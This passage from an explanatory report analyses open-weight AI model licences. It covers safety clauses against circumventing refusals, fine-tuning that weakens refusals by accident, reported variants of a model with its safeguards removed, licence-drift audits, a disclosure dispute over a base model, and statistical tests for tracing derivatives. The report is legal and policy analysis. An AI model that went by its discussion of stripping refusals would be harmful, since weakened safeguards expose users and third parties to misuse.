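Termination is the usual penalty for breaking a licence. Meta may end the Llama licence of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. Google's 2024 terms extended the same duty to derivatives. A modifier such as Birch can lose much of its work this way, because it cannot extract its own contribution from a fully fine-tuned model in usable form. Birch would keep its letters and training code but lose the tenancy model. If it had trained an adapter instead, it would keep the adapter file but have no right to run the base model that the file needs.

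If Birch modifies Alder's model, passes it to Cedar and then breaches Alder's licence, the effect on Cedar depends on where Cedar's rights come from. If each recipient holds a licence directly from Alder, Cedar's permission continues as long as Cedar complies. If Cedar's rights come through Birch, they may end when Birch's do, unless the licence provides otherwise.

### Amazon's policy for Ergo

Amazon's recent licence for Ergo has detailed safety terms. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "a fully open-weights model", but the acceptable use policy applies to every use and is in the same document as the licence, as KIberblick reports. Anyone who includes the licence with each copy, as required, therefore also passes on the policy. Meta's Llama licence instead incorporates a policy that Meta keeps on a separate page.

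The policy includes common prohibitions, such as those on fraud and on attacks against other people's systems, and also forbids users from deliberately circumventing the model's safety measures. The licence also bars them from using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. Amazon states that Ergo is not meant for people under 18.

Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. If Alder's model were Ergo, Birch could test the tenancy model, but only Dogwood could show a notice to the app's users or arrange for a person to review what the app tells them. Dogwood would first have to decide whether its app makes consequential decisions. Drafting a letter for a tenant to read and sign probably isn't one, though telling tenants whether they have grounds to resist an eviction comes much closer.

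Amazon treats high-risk uses under the EU AI Act differently. Article 6 of the Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a listed purpose such as selecting job applicants, with some exceptions. Amazon declares in its policy that Ergo is not intended, designed or tested for such uses. KIberblick reads this as leaving the risk with whoever builds the system, and does not describe it as a ban. On this reading, a firm could build a recruitment tool on a fine-tuned Ergo without breaking the licence if it met the conditions for consequential decisions, but it could not cite Amazon's tests as evidence that the model suits recruitment.

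Much of the policy therefore assigns responsibility. Amazon's licence FAQ also makes anyone who deploys the weights responsible for testing the model and adding suitable guardrails, according to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*. Customers who use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, come under the company's general cloud agreement instead of these terms, so two firms using the same model can have different duties.

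### When fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues showed that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Whether this breaches the Ergo policy depends on the word "deliberately". The FAQ, which Amazon updated on 2 December, allows users to fine-tune safety behaviour for purposes such as content moderation. A moderation tool has to read and classify hateful posts, so a model that refused to handle them would be useless. But according to KBY Technologies, users may not change safety behaviour "to intentionally circumvent safety alignment that Amazon disabled".

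The last three words of Amazon's clause are puzzling, since Amazon is unlikely to have disabled its own safety alignment. Meta's September 2024 policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures and from enabling functions that Meta has disabled. Amazon may have merged two similar prohibitions. KBY Technologies asks who decides what Amazon disabled and how anyone would check a private fine-tune, and regards the clause as "a statement of intent more than a control".

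On either wording, Birch would probably not breach the policy if it trained Ergo on tenancy letters and didn't notice that the model had lost some refusals. This is less certain if Birch tests the model, discovers the loss and publishes the model anyway. Its purpose is still to draft letters, but it now knows it is distributing a model that refuses less. If KIberblick is right that use alone can breach the licence, someone who chooses Birch's model because it no longer refuses is in a worse position than Birch, despite having modified nothing.

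Under the NVIDIA Open Model License released with the company's Cosmos video models in January 2025, anyone who bypassed, disabled or reduced the effectiveness of a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost the licence, regardless of intent. A later version made an exception for users who replaced the guardrail with a substantially similar one suited to their own use.

This rule fits Cosmos well because NVIDIA supplied those models with separate filters that check the prompt and the finished video, and a user who switches off a filter knows it. Trained refusals in a language model are harder to classify. If they count as guardrails, Birch could lose its licence through an ordinary fine-tune without knowing it. The outcome could also depend on which safety test is used. The table applies the two approaches to some common cases. It also includes OpenMDW 1.1, the licence to which NVIDIA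 is moving four of its model families.

| What the modifier does | Ergo policy (December 2026) | NVIDIA Open Model License (later version) | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on harmless data and unknowingly weakens refusals | Probably no breach | Licence may end, if refusals count as guardrails | No condition |
| Quantises the model, after which some refusals fail | Probably no breach | Licence may end, if refusals count as guardrails | No condition |
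| Trains away refusals that hinder a content moderator | Permitted, according to the FAQ | Licence may end without a suitable replacement | No condition |
| Removes all refusals on purpose and adds nothing | Breach | Licence probably ends | No condition |
| Removes refusals on purpose and adds an equally effective filter | Unclear, since the removal is deliberate | Licence continues | No condition |

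NVIDIA's text is stricter than Amazon's about accidents but more lenient towards a firm that replaces one safeguard with another. The leniency makes sense for specialised products, where a purpose-built filter may work better than the general refusals it replaces. But a firm that passes on the model does not necessarily pass on the replacement safeguard. If Birch removes the refusals and runs a filter on its own server, Cedar receives only the weights, without either safeguard.

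A rule based on intention is fairer to ordinary modifiers, who often lack the means to measure every change in a model's behaviour. But it does not cover accidental loss of safeguards, and it gives modifiers a reason not to test, since a firm that never checks whether its model has stopped refusing harmful requests cannot be accused of knowing that it has. A licence could avoid this by requiring anyone who publishes a derivative to run a named safety test and report the result. The test would cost modifiers something, but their right to use the model would not depend on the score.

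### Permissive licences and separate usage policies

NVIDIA's move to OpenMDW removed the guardrail condition from future models in those families. A permissive licence such as OpenMDW forbids no uses, sets no rules about safeguards and does not let the licensor end the licence because of what someone does with the model. Birch may train the refusals out of an OpenMDW model and publish the result, as long as it keeps the licence text and notices. Criminal law and other statutes still apply to what people do with the model.

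Stricter terms on Birch's own version give little protection against a determined user, because Cedar can avoid them by using the original weights instead.

Permissive terms have some advantages for safety work. OpenMDW covers whatever a publisher chooses to release under it, and cross includes evaluation materials among the things a model release can contain. If Alder published its safety tests under OpenMDW, Birch could rerun them on the tenancy model and adapt them to housing law without asking permission. Researchers could also weaken a model's safeguards to study them without the risk of losing their licence.

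Some developers publish a usage policy alongside a permissive licence. In August 2025, OpenAI released the models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy a few lines long. The policy states that people who use the models agree to comply with all applicable law. Unlike OpenAI's policies for ChatGPT and its other services, it does not list forbidden uses.

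Apache 2.0 does not incorporate OpenAI's policy. Its notice file carries attributions from one recipient to the next, but under the licence the file's contents "do not modify the License". Even if Birch copied the policy into that file, Cedar's permission would not depend on complying with it.

The policy might still bind some people as a contract. A firm that reads it and then downloads the model from OpenAI's page has arguably agreed to it, but Cedar has not agreed to anything in the policy by getting a compressed copy from Birch under a new name. A firm that agreed and then broke the law might be liable to OpenAI for breach of contract, but it would keep its Apache licence. Users promise only to obey the law, so the policy adds no new prohibition. Neither the policy nor the licence forbids removing the refusals from gpt-oss and using the result lawfully.

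OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get round refusals. It tested deliberately modified versions before release rather than relying on these terms to control misuse.

A longer policy, such as Alibaba's for Qwen, conflicts with Apache's broad grant in the way Chae and colleagues describe. A developer who wants a prohibition to apply to derivatives has to put it in the licence or expressly incorporate it there, and can then no longer describe the terms as plain Apache 2.0. The developer can still use a separate policy to tell well-meaning users what it considers unsafe, and a host can adopt that policy as a rule for its own customers.

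### Commercial terms

Restrictive licences often also contain commercial limits, which readers can mistake for safety terms. Under section 3 of Ergo's licence, a company that runs a "Model as a Service business" needs a separate written agreement with Amazon before it offers Ergo or a customised version, if its group's gross revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in any twelve months. AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) explains that such a business lets third parties run or fine-tune models, and that these third parties control the inputs and receive the outputs. Firms that use Ergo as a component of their own product are exempt.

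The clause covers customised versions, so it also applies to Birch's fine-tune. A large host would need Amazon's agreement to sell access to the tenancy model, but Dogwood could build the same model into its housing app without one. The limit depends on the whole group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, and not on how much harm the model could do. A consulting group with 30 million dollars in revenue would therefore need an agreement to run even a small hosting service, while a specialist host earning 19 million dollars from Ergo alone would not.

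Other licences set different thresholds or none. OpenMDW 1.1 has no revenue test. The hosting condition for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, applies from 10 billion dollars in revenue, 500 times Ergo's threshold, according to AI Founders. Meta's Llama licences require companies to get a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

The Llama licence also shows that commercial and safety terms can pass to recipients differently. Someone who receives Llama, or a derivative of it, as part of a finished product is exempt from the 700-million-user clause but not from the acceptable use policy. However, not all of the terms in the Llama 4 policy forbid harmful uses. One withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union.

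A commercial clause can still affect safety. When a large host has to negotiate with Amazon, Amazon can ask it to monitor customers or take down dangerous derivatives, and the contract would bind the host even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. Smaller hosts don't have to negotiate. Within two days of Ergo's release, six outside providers, most of them smaller companies, had listed it on the model marketplace OpenRouter. It is not publicly known whether any of the larger inference clouds has signed an agreement.

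### The dispute over use restrictions

Supporters of open-source software have long opposed licences that restrict what people may do with a program. The Open Source Definition rules out such restrictions, and the Free Software Foundation lists the freedom to run a program for any purpose first among its essential freedoms. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), the foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, compares software with such conditions to a pen sold with rules about what its owner may write. He also doubts that the conditions would work where they matter most. A ban on torture would fail, he argues, because licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that practises torture would ignore them.

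Vague wording makes the restrictions harder to follow. The CreativeML OpenRAIL licences forbid people to generate information for use in the administration of justice, for example by predicting whether someone will commit a crime. If Birch fine-tunes a model under such terms and a tenant files one of its letters with a housing tribunal, the words may cover the letter, although the example suggests that the drafters had something different in mind. This uncertainty would lead a cautious firm to choose another model but would not stop a careless one, which is the firm the clause should deter.

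Restrictions also accumulate when people combine models, because each parent model's licence may restrict slightly different uses. A copyleft parent's licence may not allow any use restrictions, as with Elm's and Fir's models. Use restrictions can also take a model outside the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues for responsible AI licences on the grounds that the ethical guidelines many organisations have published are hard to enforce. A licence can turn some of the same principles into legal conditions while developers continue to share code and models. The argument is persuasive for developers who would otherwise keep a model private, because a restricted release gives users more than no release. It is less persuasive for developers who would otherwise have chosen a permissive licence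 such as Apache 2.0.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) addresses inconsistent licence terms. It combined interviews with an analysis of licence clauses and counts of their use, and found that roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with behavioural-use clauses by the end of 2023. It recommends standard clauses that can vary in fields such as medicine, and software tools to help developers choose among them.

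Standard clauses would remove much of the incompatibility between restricted models. If both parent models had the same list of forbidden uses, Cedar would have only one list to pass on, and modifiers would have fewer unfamiliar phrases to interpret. Standard clauses would not reconcile restricted models with copyleft ones. They also would not satisfy Stallman, who objects to developers having this power over users at all. The adoption figures show that many developers want to set limits, but they do not measure whether users changed their behaviour.

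Stallman's argument about enforcement applies best to governments and determined criminals, and less well to ordinary companies. A firm like Dogwood has lawyers, customers and a reputation, and it may well drop a product that a licence forbids. Use restrictions can therefore influence commercial deployment even if they stop few malicious users. Unclear terms also burden these firms the most, so a short list of specific prohibitions is easier to defend than a long list that covers ordinary legal or medical work.

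## How often licence terms survive in published derivatives

Flow-down clauses work only if the people who publish derivatives pass the terms on. Four audits from 2025 and 2026 used public records on Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub to check whether they do. All four found that licence terms or notices often go missing as people reuse models. Researchers call a change of licence during reuse "licence drift". The audits measured different things, so their headline percentages can't be compared directly.

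Alder's terms could get lost in several ways. Birch could label its tenancy model Apache 2.0 even though Alder's licence forbids certain uses, which would probably misstate what recipients may do. Cedar could use the correct label but leave out the licence text it has to include. Dogwood could publish the code of its housing app under the MIT licence while the code loads a restricted model. Dogwood may have done nothing wrong, because an MIT licence on its code need not cover the model.

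### How many models name their base model

An auditor can compare a derivative with its parent only if somebody has recorded which model the parent is. On Hugging Face, uploaders can record this in the metadata of the model's page. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025. Uploaders had named a base model for 568,496 of them (29.6%) and training datasets for only 7.1%. The other 1.35 million models include both original models and derivatives whose makers did not declare a base, and the metadata can't be used to tell them apart.

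*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the same kind of metadata to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Some other families ran to nearly 40 generations. The model with the most direct children was FLUX.1 [dev], which has a non-commercial licence.

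Documentation also gets shorter from one generation to the next. Where parent and child both had a model card, the child's was on average about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Someone in Cedar's position would often learn little from such a card about what Birch had changed.

### Changed labels on derivatives

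Of the four audits, only the one by Laufer and colleagues directly compares derivatives with the models they come from. It covers 320,065 recorded links between a parent model and a derivative, each of which has a single licence tag. The two tags differed in 14.98% of the links, or about 48,000.

For each pair of the 20 most common licences, the researchers recorded which way most of the licence changes went. They then looked for one ranking, from upstream to downstream, that fitted as many of these directions as possible. The best ranking fitted 132 of 140 directions and 84% of individual changes. Google's Gemma licence came first, so derivatives tend to lose that label and seldom gain it. When the label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 licences and two OpenRAIL licences came next.

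The general movement is towards fewer restrictions, but the ranking does not run consistently from strict to permissive. For example, the Llama 3.3 licence comes after MIT. The 14.98% is an average over all licences, so the rate for Gemma derivatives alone could be much higher or lower.

A changed licence label does not by itself prove a breach. Someone who modifies an MIT-licensed model may publish the result under Apache 2.0 or stricter terms, and the audit counts that change along with the others. A change from Gemma to Apache 2.0 is more suspicious, because the older Gemma terms carry over to derivatives. But the Gemma terms also allow additional terms, and the tag has room for only one licence. Birch might choose "Apache 2.0" to describe its own contribution and include Google's agreement as a separate file, which an auditor would find only by opening the repository.

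A derivative can also keep the "gemma" tag and still breach the licence, if its maker omits the agreement and the notice of changes that Google requires. The share of changed labels could therefore be higher or lower than the share of breaches. It also leaves out derivatives that do not declare a base model, and a person who deliberately drops the original terms has good reason not to declare one.

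Anyone repeating the audit now would have to separate the Gemma versions, because an Apache label on a derivative of Gemma 4 is correct.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and behavioural pressures towards openness outweigh the fear of legal enforcement. That would explain the direction of the changes, but so would carelessness. An uploader who has always published software under Apache 2.0 may choose it again without reading the parent model's licence, and the tags don't show why a licence was chosen.

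### Missing licence texts and notices

A repository can have the correct licence label but not include the licence terms. Even permissive licences require people to pass on the licence text and existing notices. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether repositories included these. They linked training datasets to models and models to applications on GitHub, and kept the cases where all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. They scanned each repository for a nearly complete licence text and a copyright notice naming a rights holder.

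Of 4,077 models, 171 had the licence text, 197 had a copyright notice and 132, or 3.2%, had both. Of the 16,408 applications, 74.2% had both. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the design of the two sites. GitHub users usually put a licence file in the main folder, whereas Hugging Face users pick a licence in the model card's metadata and often add no file.

Large organisations did no better. Jewitt and colleagues separately checked 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations with verified accounts. Only seven had both the licence text and the notice, three each from Intel and the research institute Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of the 116 items from Google or the 133 from Meta included the licence text.

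This result mostly concerns original releases. More than half of the 462 items come from Google and Meta, and a few come from publishers such as Unsloth, which converts other people's models. A developer does not breach its own licence by omitting the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the text, reuse may fall outside the licence and expose users to copyright claims. That is a reasonable worry for a cautious company, although a developer that labelled its own model "MIT" would have trouble suing someone who relied on the label.

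The omission causes more difficulty at the next step, because Birch can find the standard Apache text online and add it to the tenancy model but can't preserve a copyright notice that Alder never wrote. Even when a model had a notice, applications seldom reproduced it. The researchers examined 2,104 links between applications and models that had both documents, and found the model's copyright notice in 121 of the applications, or 5.75%. They searched for the original wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so a developer who credited the model in other words would count as having dropped the notice.

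The scan itself seems reliable for models. The researchers scanned only files chosen by name and checked this shortcut against full scans of 364 model repositories. It missed the licence completely in eight of them.

The main audit did not cover Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL licences. A missing licence text matters more with these, because a reader can't work out the forbidden uses from a one-word label. The researchers' wider sample of 6,664 models included restrictive licences, and 93.4% of the models in it had no separate licence file. Some publishers may have put the terms in the model card or linked to them, which would inform a careful reader but might not satisfy a duty to supply a copy.

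### Licences on applications that use a model

Two further audits, from the same group at Queen's University in Canada, trace models into the software that uses them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) started with metadata on 1.6 million models, collected up to April 2025. They selected 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They then checked that the code loaded the model and did not just name it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in about 136,000 software projects.

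The researchers grouped the licences into categories and drew up a table of compatible combinations. One category, "ML licences", contains licences written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL and Llama, which often restrict use. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568, or 35.5%, were conflicts according to the table. In 109,214 of these, an application under a permissive licence used a model under an ML licence. Only 0.4% of the applications using models under ML licences carried an ML licence.

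The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on the table used to identify conflicts. It falls to 1.1% with a table from an earlier study of models in software, and to 3.2% with one based on the European Commission's licensing tool. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older tables miss the special terms of ML licences, which is a good reason for writing a new one. Under their rule, an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence.

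But whether an application has that duty depends on what its developer distributes. A Python program that loads a model by its Hugging Face name usually contains no weights. When someone runs it, their computer downloads the model from the original page, and the original licence still applies. If Dogwood publishes such a program under the MIT licence, that licence covers only Dogwood's code. Dogwood would relicense the model only if it bundled the weights with the code and offered the whole package under MIT.

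The group also found that 81.5% of projects that use closed models through a provider's API have permissive licences. Their developers never had the weights, so they can only have been licensing their own code. Many of the developers behind the 35.5% were probably doing the same.

These mismatches can still weaken a safety condition without anyone breaching a licence. A company that builds a product on Dogwood's code after seeing its MIT licence may never learn that the model's developer forbids some uses. Most of the conflicts would be easy to repair, since the researchers' prototype tool could suggest at least one compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of cases.

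The fourth audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Much of that figure comes from a few widely used datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K, rather than from what people do to models. Applications also contribute, since about a quarter of the chains with a licensed model ended at an application with no declared licence. One such application uses SOLAR-10.7B, a language model whose licence bars commercial use, but the application's labelling does not warn of this.

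The researchers then examined the 87,639 chains with a declared licence at every stage. Between model and application, the ML category survived in 4.2% of cases, and 77.9% of ML-licensed models led to applications with a permissive label. StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, had 321 downstream applications that declared a licence, and 314 of them dropped the ML category. Copyleft terms survived this step more often, in 39.0% of cases. Software developers have tools that check for copyleft, but few of those tools detect a ban on using a model for surveillance.

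The 4.2% depends partly on the method of counting. A chain is one combination of a dataset, a model and an application, so a model with many declared datasets is counted many times. The text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 declares 21 datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for up to 34,776 chains. The sample also includes only models with declared training data, which are a small minority on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels without reading the licence texts. The earlier point about code that contains no weights also applies here.

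The same group reports survival rates of 0.4% and 4.2% for ML licences at the same step. The tenfold difference probably comes from the choice of models and the unit of counting, so neither should be treated as a precise rate for the whole field. Both rates are very low, though, so someone who reads only an application's licence will rarely find the restrictions on the model inside it.

| Audit | What the researchers compared | Main result | What remains uncertain |
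|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | Licence tags in 320,065 parent-child links | 14.98% of tags differ | Whether the parent's licence allowed the change |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Licence categories in 362,424 model-application links | 35.5% conflict under the researchers' own table | Whether the application's developer distributed the model |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026, on missing documents | Licence texts and notices for 4,077 permissively labelled models | 3.2% have both; 7 of 462 items from leading organisations do | Whether restrictively licensed models do better |
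| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026, on complete chains | Licence categories in 87,639 dataset-model-application chains | ML licences survive 4.2% of steps from model to application | Whether undeclared chains follow the same pattern |

Three of the four audits share authors and much of their method, so the agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. None of them measured whether people used models in forbidden ways, and users may obey or break Alder's licence whether or not they have read it.

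### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

These audits can't detect when a company has built a closed product on an open-weight model without saying so. For example, the American company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor credited the model's performance to its own training and did not mention that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

A software developer known as Fynn discovered the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi within hours, by finding Kimi's name in a model identifier that Cursor's software was sending. Fynn's post about it drew 2.6 million views, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn noted that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection, and said the failure to block it in Composer 2 was probably an oversight. Cursor soon blocked it.

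Cursor appeared large enough that Moonshot's licence would require it to display "Kimi K2.5" in its product's interface. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's reported revenue at an annual rate of two billion dollars, or about 167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's revenue threshold for this requirement. But VibecodedThis reported in *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* that the interface showed only the name "Composer 2".

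Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) also covered these remarks. Robinson's account may be a fair answer to the charge that Composer 2 was merely Kimi under another name, but it has no bearing on the licence, which sets no minimum share that the original must contribute.

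According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026), the company compared possible base models on its own tests and chose Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights. It continued training the model on a large dataset, mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, and allowed this training to change every weight. This is full fine-tuning on a very large scale, so Composer 2 is a derivative of Kimi K2.5.

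Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a public statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, and said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Robinson also said Cursor believed it was following the licence through its agreements with Fireworks.

Whether Cursor breached the licence depends on those agreements. A licensor can offer a customer different terms from the public ones, so if Moonshot or its authorised partner had waived the display requirement, Cursor did not have to credit Kimi. If the agreements covered only hosting and training services, the public licence still applied and the interface should have named Kimi. Moonshot did not mention the display clause in its statement. VentureBeat concluded that the use was commercially licensed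 but that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement.

The dispute ended when Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake and Robinson promised that the company would name the base model in future releases. The technical report does name it. Naming Kimi in a report would not satisfy a clause about the product's interface, though the commercial agreements may have replaced that clause. Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, was also built on Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so the business relationship seems to have continued.

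Although no safety condition in the licence was at stake, customers who don't know a product's base model can't look up that model's test results or known faults, or tell when a problem found in it might affect the product they use. In this case, customers learned the base model's name because Cursor had left an identifier visible and an outsider with the necessary skill happened to look.

### Variants with the safeguards removed

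The Ergo variants that KIberblick reported a day after the model's release show people disregarding a term written specifically for safety, despite the model's size. Even the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. It is too large for a home computer, which limits who can run the variants, but a company with its own servers could run them, as could anyone who rented suitable machines. Smaller models don't have even this limit.

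KIberblick did not name the variants or say how many there were or how often they were downloaded, so its report shows how quickly they appeared but not how widely people use them. One day's evidence also cannot show that the prohibition had no effect, because companies that decided against modifying Ergo's safeguards would have left no public trace.

The records behind the four audits would be a poor basis for a wider count of derivatives with their safeguards removed. Someone who removes a model's safeguards can still name the correct base model, keep the right licence tag and enclose every required document, and that derivative's records would then be better than most of those in the audits. Birch's tenancy model might have the same metadata if it had lost some refusals by accident. Searching for uploaders who advertise the removal would miss those who don't, so a reliable count would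 require testing how the models behave.

Download figures don't show how many people use a model, because they only record file transfers from one site. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, while other users may download the same file repeatedly or get their copies elsewhere. A count of models without safeguards would not show how many breach their licences, since permissive licences allow the removal of safeguards.

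## Tracing and enforcing terms against third parties

Suppose Alder finds a model on a public hub that behaves much like its own but has an unfamiliar name and no licence. To enforce a term, Alder must show that the model descends from its own and that the term binds whoever published it. It also needs a remedy for the breach, which could come from a court, the host or Alder itself.

### Declared lineage

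The easiest evidence to get is the uploader's own statement. If the model's Hugging Face page names Alder's model as its base, Alder has an admission and needs little else. But many derivatives are uploaded without a named base, and makers who dropped the licence on purpose are probably less likely to name one.

Records kept in good faith can also be wrong. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model many researchers use, describes its training data as a collection of text with the duplicates removed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports very strong statistical evidence that the model was actually trained on the version with duplicates.

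Alder can find exact copies of its files by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so to find derivatives Alder needs a test that still works when the weights have changed.

### A test on the weights

When both sets of weights are available, Alder can use a method from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The tester tries to disprove the null hypothesis that the two models are statistically independent, as they are if their makers began training from separately drawn random weights.

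The method relies on the order of a neural network's hidden units, small components that each compute one number. Each layer contains thousands of them, and their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900 in a layer, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. Two models trained separately would therefore not be expected to have similar units in the same positions, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model's units but leaves them where they were.

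The tester pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the best overall match. If unit i pairs with unit π(i), and the layer has h units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

In a layer of four units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4 gives r = 1, the result expected from a fine-tuned copy, while 3, 1, 4, 2 gives r = 0. The tester converts each layer's correlation into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent, and then combines the layers.

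Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same structure as Meta's smallest Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. The p-values are exact, so the tester can choose the rate of false accusations. At a threshold of one in a million, the test would wrongly link one in a million independent pairs, on average.

The test also works after heavy fine-tuning. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5% of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Birch's few thousand tenancy letters would hardly change the order of the units. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

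A person who knows about the test can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The researchers therefore designed another version, which pairs one model's units with the other's twice, each time using a different set of internal signals. A shuffle should rearrange both sets in the same way, so if the two pairings agree, the models are probably related. This version still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced one of a model's layers with one trained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. It has no mathematical guarantee against false positives, although its results on 141 pairs of independent models were distributed as true p-values would be.

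A positive result does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. If Alder had built its model on an older open one, Cedar might have started from that older model too, and would then have no obligations to Alder. The test also treats a model trained only on another model's outputs as independent, so it cannot help enforce terms against such models, which Google's older Gemma licence can cover.

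### Tests that need only outputs

If Dogwood runs a model on its own server, Alder can prompt the model but cannot inspect its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to Alder's model and Dogwood's and calculates μ, the share of prompts on which they produce the same next token. The tester then measures how often Dogwood's model agrees with each of several control models that are not its ancestors.

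For each control model i, the null hypothesis is μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect agrees with Alder's model no more often than with that control. The tester declares a derivation only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control, with an overall 5% limit on errors due to chance. The researchers applied the test to more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all fairly small. Between 90% and 95% of the derivations it declared were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real derivations. The test is more likely to miss a heavily fine-tuned derivative, because such a model answers less like its parent.

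This null hypothesis concerns how similar two models are, not whether one descends from the other. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that two medical models could agree unusually often because they do the same job. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a real parent and derivative. The 5% limit does not cover the error of inferring descent from such similarity.

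The format of the prompts also affects the results. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compared several output tests on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With each test set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of the related ones, while the new method, Stemma, found 87.8%. Much of the gap arose because some models received plain text and others received prompts in a chat format. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best older method found 81.6%.

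Stemma tests whether one model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes, as a teacher might to catch copying in an exam. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the tester picks 40 that the original model confidently gets wrong in the same way whatever the order of the options, avoiding mistakes that an unrelated model tends to make. The score is the share of the suspect model's answers that match the original's. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B shared 39 of the 40 answers, while a separately trained Qwen model shared 10. The related models in the main comparison included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions.

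Even a 1% error rate can produce many false accusations when a developer searches widely. Suppose Alder tests 1,000 hosted models, of which 20 derive from its own. At Stemma's reported rates, Alder would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on the scores alone and recommend combining them with licensing and development records.

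A developer that recorded the order of its training data can get firmer evidence from outputs. Language models retain slightly more from recent training examples than from earlier ones, and fine-tuning doesn't fully erase this pattern. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues takes as its null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. It measures the rank correlation between the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and that example's place in the training order. Because developers normally shuffle their data, an unrelated model's probabilities would correlate with the order only by chance, even if its makers used the same texts.

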